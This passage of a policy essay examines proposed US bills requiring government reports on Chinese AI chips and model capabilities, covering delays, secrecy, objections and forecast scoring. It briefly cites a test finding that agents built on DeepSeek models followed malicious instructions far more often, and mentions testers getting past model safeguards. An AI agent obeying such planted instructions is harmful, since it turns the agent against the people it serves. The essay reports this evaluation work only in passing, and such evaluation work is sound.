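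A chip count by itself could mislead in the same way as the Huawei figures. The three public items leave out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, though both are among the 16 subjects. The public part also doesn't have to say how powerful the chips are, so a country that made a million weak chips would look stronger than one that made 300,000 powerful ones.

Neither bill requires anyone to publish the report. The departments would send it to committees of Congress, which could choose whether to post the unclassified part. The House addressed a similar omission in this year's defence bill. It adopted an amendment that would make the Pentagon publish summaries of its twice-yearly reports on its own policy for autonomous and AI systems, according to *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments from the House Republican Cloakroom.

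Only the Senate version makes the three public items subject to "protection of sources and methods". It also sends the report to both intelligence committees, whose staff could compare the public text with the secret reports behind it. The House version sends the report only to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee.

H.R. 6909 would order the intelligence agencies to produce an estimate on Chinese AI, covering bias, training data, influence operations, surveillance and risks to democratic norms. The bill begins with a finding that Chinese AI systems may contain political or discriminatory biases. It doesn't require the estimate to cover how capable Chinese models are or how far they trail American ones.

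### Progress in Congress

On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Moylan's bill by 47 votes to 0, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). At the same meeting it voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite opposition from the White House's AI adviser. Members who disagree about selling chips to China can still agree to ask for figures, because doing so doesn't block any company's sales.

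In June Moylan tried to attach his report to the annual defence bill through the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Cloakroom's list of floor amendments does not include it, but the list skips one number and may be incomplete. The House did adopt an amendment that tells the Pentagon's digital and AI office to prioritise tracking Chinese AI. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, lists a more ambitious proposal in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). It would add China's progress towards artificial general intelligence to the Pentagon's annual China report.

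The Senate version is much newer. It was introduced on 7 August, and as of late August the American Institute of Physics tracking page, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action.

The proposed intelligence estimate has made less visible progress. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) did not mention it in its July summary of its yearly bill. The AI chapter of the Senate's intelligence bill doesn't order one, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But there is a recent precedent, since the intelligence act of December 2025 orders an estimate of Chinese advances in biotechnology (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025).

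By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A new text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), combines the year's defence, intelligence and State Department bills. A new reporting requirement is most likely to become law as part of a large bill like this one. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

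### Results within three days

Remler's main complaint is about delay. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models were released. Customers did not wait for these assessments before adopting Chinese models. In early 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service popular with start-ups, were all Chinese. Remler also argues that a large company or ministry finds it hard to change models once it has built its systems around one, so a late warning helps it less.

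He wants the Commerce Department to announce in advance which developers it will cover, including at least seven Chinese companies, and to run a standard set of tests on each major release. Congress would give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for the work. Announcing the list and standardizing the tests would make it harder for officials to choose tests based on their results. The theory of persuasion recommends this kind of commitment.

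Three days is very short, however. CAISI and its British partner took a week to publish only two cyber tests of Kimi K3. A 72-hour report could cover little more than automated tests, and the testers would have hardly any time to find out whether a bad score came from the model or from their own set-up. Remler's timetable also gives officials up to a day longer for the classified findings than for the public ones, so they might publish a reassuring result before the classified tests contradicted it. He replies that even a preliminary evaluation is better than none. That seems right if the first report is clearly labelled preliminary and gives a date for the full one.

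Remler proposes that the Department of Energy's laboratories run secret tests covering military planning, biological weapons and autonomous hacking. The testers would have to produce "declassifiable summaries and risk ratings" as they went. Analysts would know from the start that the public would read part of their work, unlike those who wrote the 2007 estimate on Iran.

### What regular reports could settle

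Supporters mostly want Congress, the administration and the public to argue from the same facts. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the House bill, argues in *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) that policymakers now decide on export controls without adequate information. Kakutani adds that private companies make many of the important decisions and can't see classified reports.

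As an example of the confusion, he cites estimates that smugglers have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned Nvidia chips into China, and one researcher's estimate that nearly three million chips made in Taiwan reached Huawei in breach of American controls. These estimates count different things, and an official table with clear definitions would at least list them separately. It might not narrow the range for smuggling much, because smugglers hide their shipments from governments too.

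People may also stop debating a number too early once there is an official figure. Kakutani treats the Commerce Department's 2025 ceiling of 200,000 Huawei chips as established fact and wants the new report to update it every year. A month after his article, SemiAnalysis estimated that the true number was about four times as high.

A series of reports would be a better check on officials than any single number. If the Commerce Department had published a figure of 200,000 in one report, it would have found it awkward to publish a few million in the next without explanation. The Senate's intelligence bill would add a secret check by requiring the DNI to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. The president and the intelligence committees would see that analysis, so an official who told reporters that a sale was harmless would know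 that Congress had another account.

Regular publication would also warn the people who protect computer networks. Remler cites CAISI's finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. A hospital can use that finding when choosing a model.

### Objections and replies

Some of the requested details could expose sources. Kakutani wants the public report to estimate the mix of Chinese and Western chips in the servers of companies such as DeepSeek. Few people outside the company could know that, so an accurate figure would send its security staff looking for the leak. The usual reply is to publish ranges and national totals instead of details about one company. The Senate bill's exception for sources and methods goes further and would let officials omit a figure altogether. That protects informants but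 also gives officials a respectable excuse to omit embarrassing numbers. Requiring officials to print "withheld" in place of any required item they omit would show readers that something is missing.

Publication could also make laboratories race harder. The danger is greatest when a report shows that the rival is close, because the race models predict that laboratories cut safety most then. A laboratory can learn little about how close its rival is from a yearly chip count. Model scores reveal more, but companies and testing institutes already publish them, so leaving them out of the report would hardly slow a race. The objection is much harder to answer when the report contains new intelligence about an unreleased model. The Senate's intelligence bill offers a partial alternative, a three-year trial in which the NSA would share threat information with leading AI developers. Private sharing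 keeps the news from the public and probably from the Chinese laboratory, but the American laboratories could still speed up in response.

A third worry is that officials will slant the summaries. Both bills would require the Commerce Department to assess how well American export controls work, although the department administers those controls itself. Under the House bill, the report is also meant to help keep the controls up to date and preserve America's "strategic advantage". Officials writing for that purpose have reason to find that Chinese progress is alarming and that the controls are holding it back. Supporters can answer that officials already publish slanted claims, and that a fixed list of questions at least limits what they can leave out. But the list would restrain them much more if more than three of its items had to be public.

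Finally, the reports could give China free testing. If CAISI describes how it got past a model's safeguards, the developer can repair them in the next version without paying for the research. This matters less for open-weight models, because people keep using the old copies and need the warning. Testers can also limit what developers learn by publishing scores but keeping the questions private. If a published estimate of China's chip production is badly wrong, Beijing learns what the United States can't see and could use false records to keep the estimate wrong.

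### Safeguards in the bills and missing from them

Both versions of the bill set a fixed date for the report, which stops officials from releasing it just before a vote or a summit, but neither penalizes lateness. A year is a sensible interval for counting chips, because factories take a long time to build, but it is too long for models. With a capability lag of four to eight months, a report on last year's best Chinese model would describe something that laboratories and attackers had already replaced. Publishing two reports a year, as Remler prefers, would help, and publishing separate test results soon after each model's release would help more.

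American figures belong beside the Chinese ones. Both bills require this "where applicable", which would avoid the main fault of the first *Soviet Military Power*. Remler warns that a focus on relative position "breeds complacency and defeatism in equal measure", since people relax when the American lead grows and despair when it shrinks, without asking what Chinese models can do. He would report whether a model has crossed a specific threshold, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Network defenders need to know this regardless of what American models can do. A legislator deciding whether to fund a crash programme also needs the comparison, so a good report would include both.

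Neither bill requires confidence levels or dissents. The Senate's intelligence bill would turn the agencies' analytic standards into law, but only for intelligence products, and a Commerce Department report probably wouldn't count as one. Congress could require each agency's figure where they differ, because the disagreement can tell readers more than either number. A hypothetical entry might read: "Commerce estimates 400,000 chips, with moderate confidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates 900,000, because it includes chips made from stockpiled Taiwanese parts."

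The same Senate bill would require the DNI to tell the intelligence committees and the national archivist about certain declassifications. Individual agencies would have to notify them when releasing a secret because the public interest outweighs the harm. The committees could then ask what the agencies had kept back. As the committee describes it, the rule doesn't cover releases by the president.

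Scoring past judgments would show readers how much to trust new ones. The bills unintentionally allow something close to this, because they require both projections of chip production and later counts. If "year" means calendar year, the 2027 report would count the chips made in 2026 and project the number for 2028, and the 2029 report would give the actual count for 2028. With four annual reports, from 2027 to 2030, readers could check only the first two projections.

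Judgments in words need a different test. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the probability the analyst gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. However, a single report contains too few judgments to judge an agency fairly. If an agency makes ten independent predictions, each with the 70 per cent chance of being right that it claims, it will still get five or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time. Officials might also make easy predictions to protect their record, so someone outside the agency should choose the questions.

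Outside reviewers with security clearances could do that, and could also compare the public text with the annex. The bills let the departments consult universities, companies and even news organisations, but the departments would choose whom to ask and could ignore the advice. Reviewers would be more useful if Congress appointed them, gave them the whole file, and let them publish a short statement on whether the public text fairly represents the annex. The people best qualified to judge an AI model often work for its developer's competitors, so Congress would also need rules on conflicts of interest.

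### Vouching for a secret

A government can ask an ally to vouch for a finding whose details are too dangerous to publish. For example, if an American laboratory testing an unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the US government could announce the weakness without naming the algorithm or describing the method. An allied cybersecurity agency could then publicly confirm the finding.

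A second opinion on a secret claim adds more when the second party can check the claim than when it can only repeat it. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 60 per cent chance of being true, and an ally would confirm a true claim 95 per cent of the time. If the ally makes its own check and would wrongly confirm a false claim 10 per cent of the time, its confirmation raises the chance to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04), or 93 per cent. If the ally just reads the same briefing and would confirm a false claim 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.32), or 64 per cent.

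Any competent cryptographer who sees an attack can check the mathematics independently. An ally can likewise test a Chinese model that it can download. For an unreleased model, it would usually have to rely on the same agent's report or intercepted message as the United States. Britain may have done this with some of the claims about Russia in 2022. Unless the ally had sources of its own, its support would add little to the original claim.

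In the imagined case, keeping the algorithm secret could also make readers lose trust in sound systems, because they wouldn't know which ones were weak. The warning could still be useful if it included advice on what to do. If the weakness didn't affect newer encryption standards, organisations could move to those without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. A public warning about a secret Chinese model could likewise list the kinds of flaw software companies should fix first, without revealing how anyone knew.
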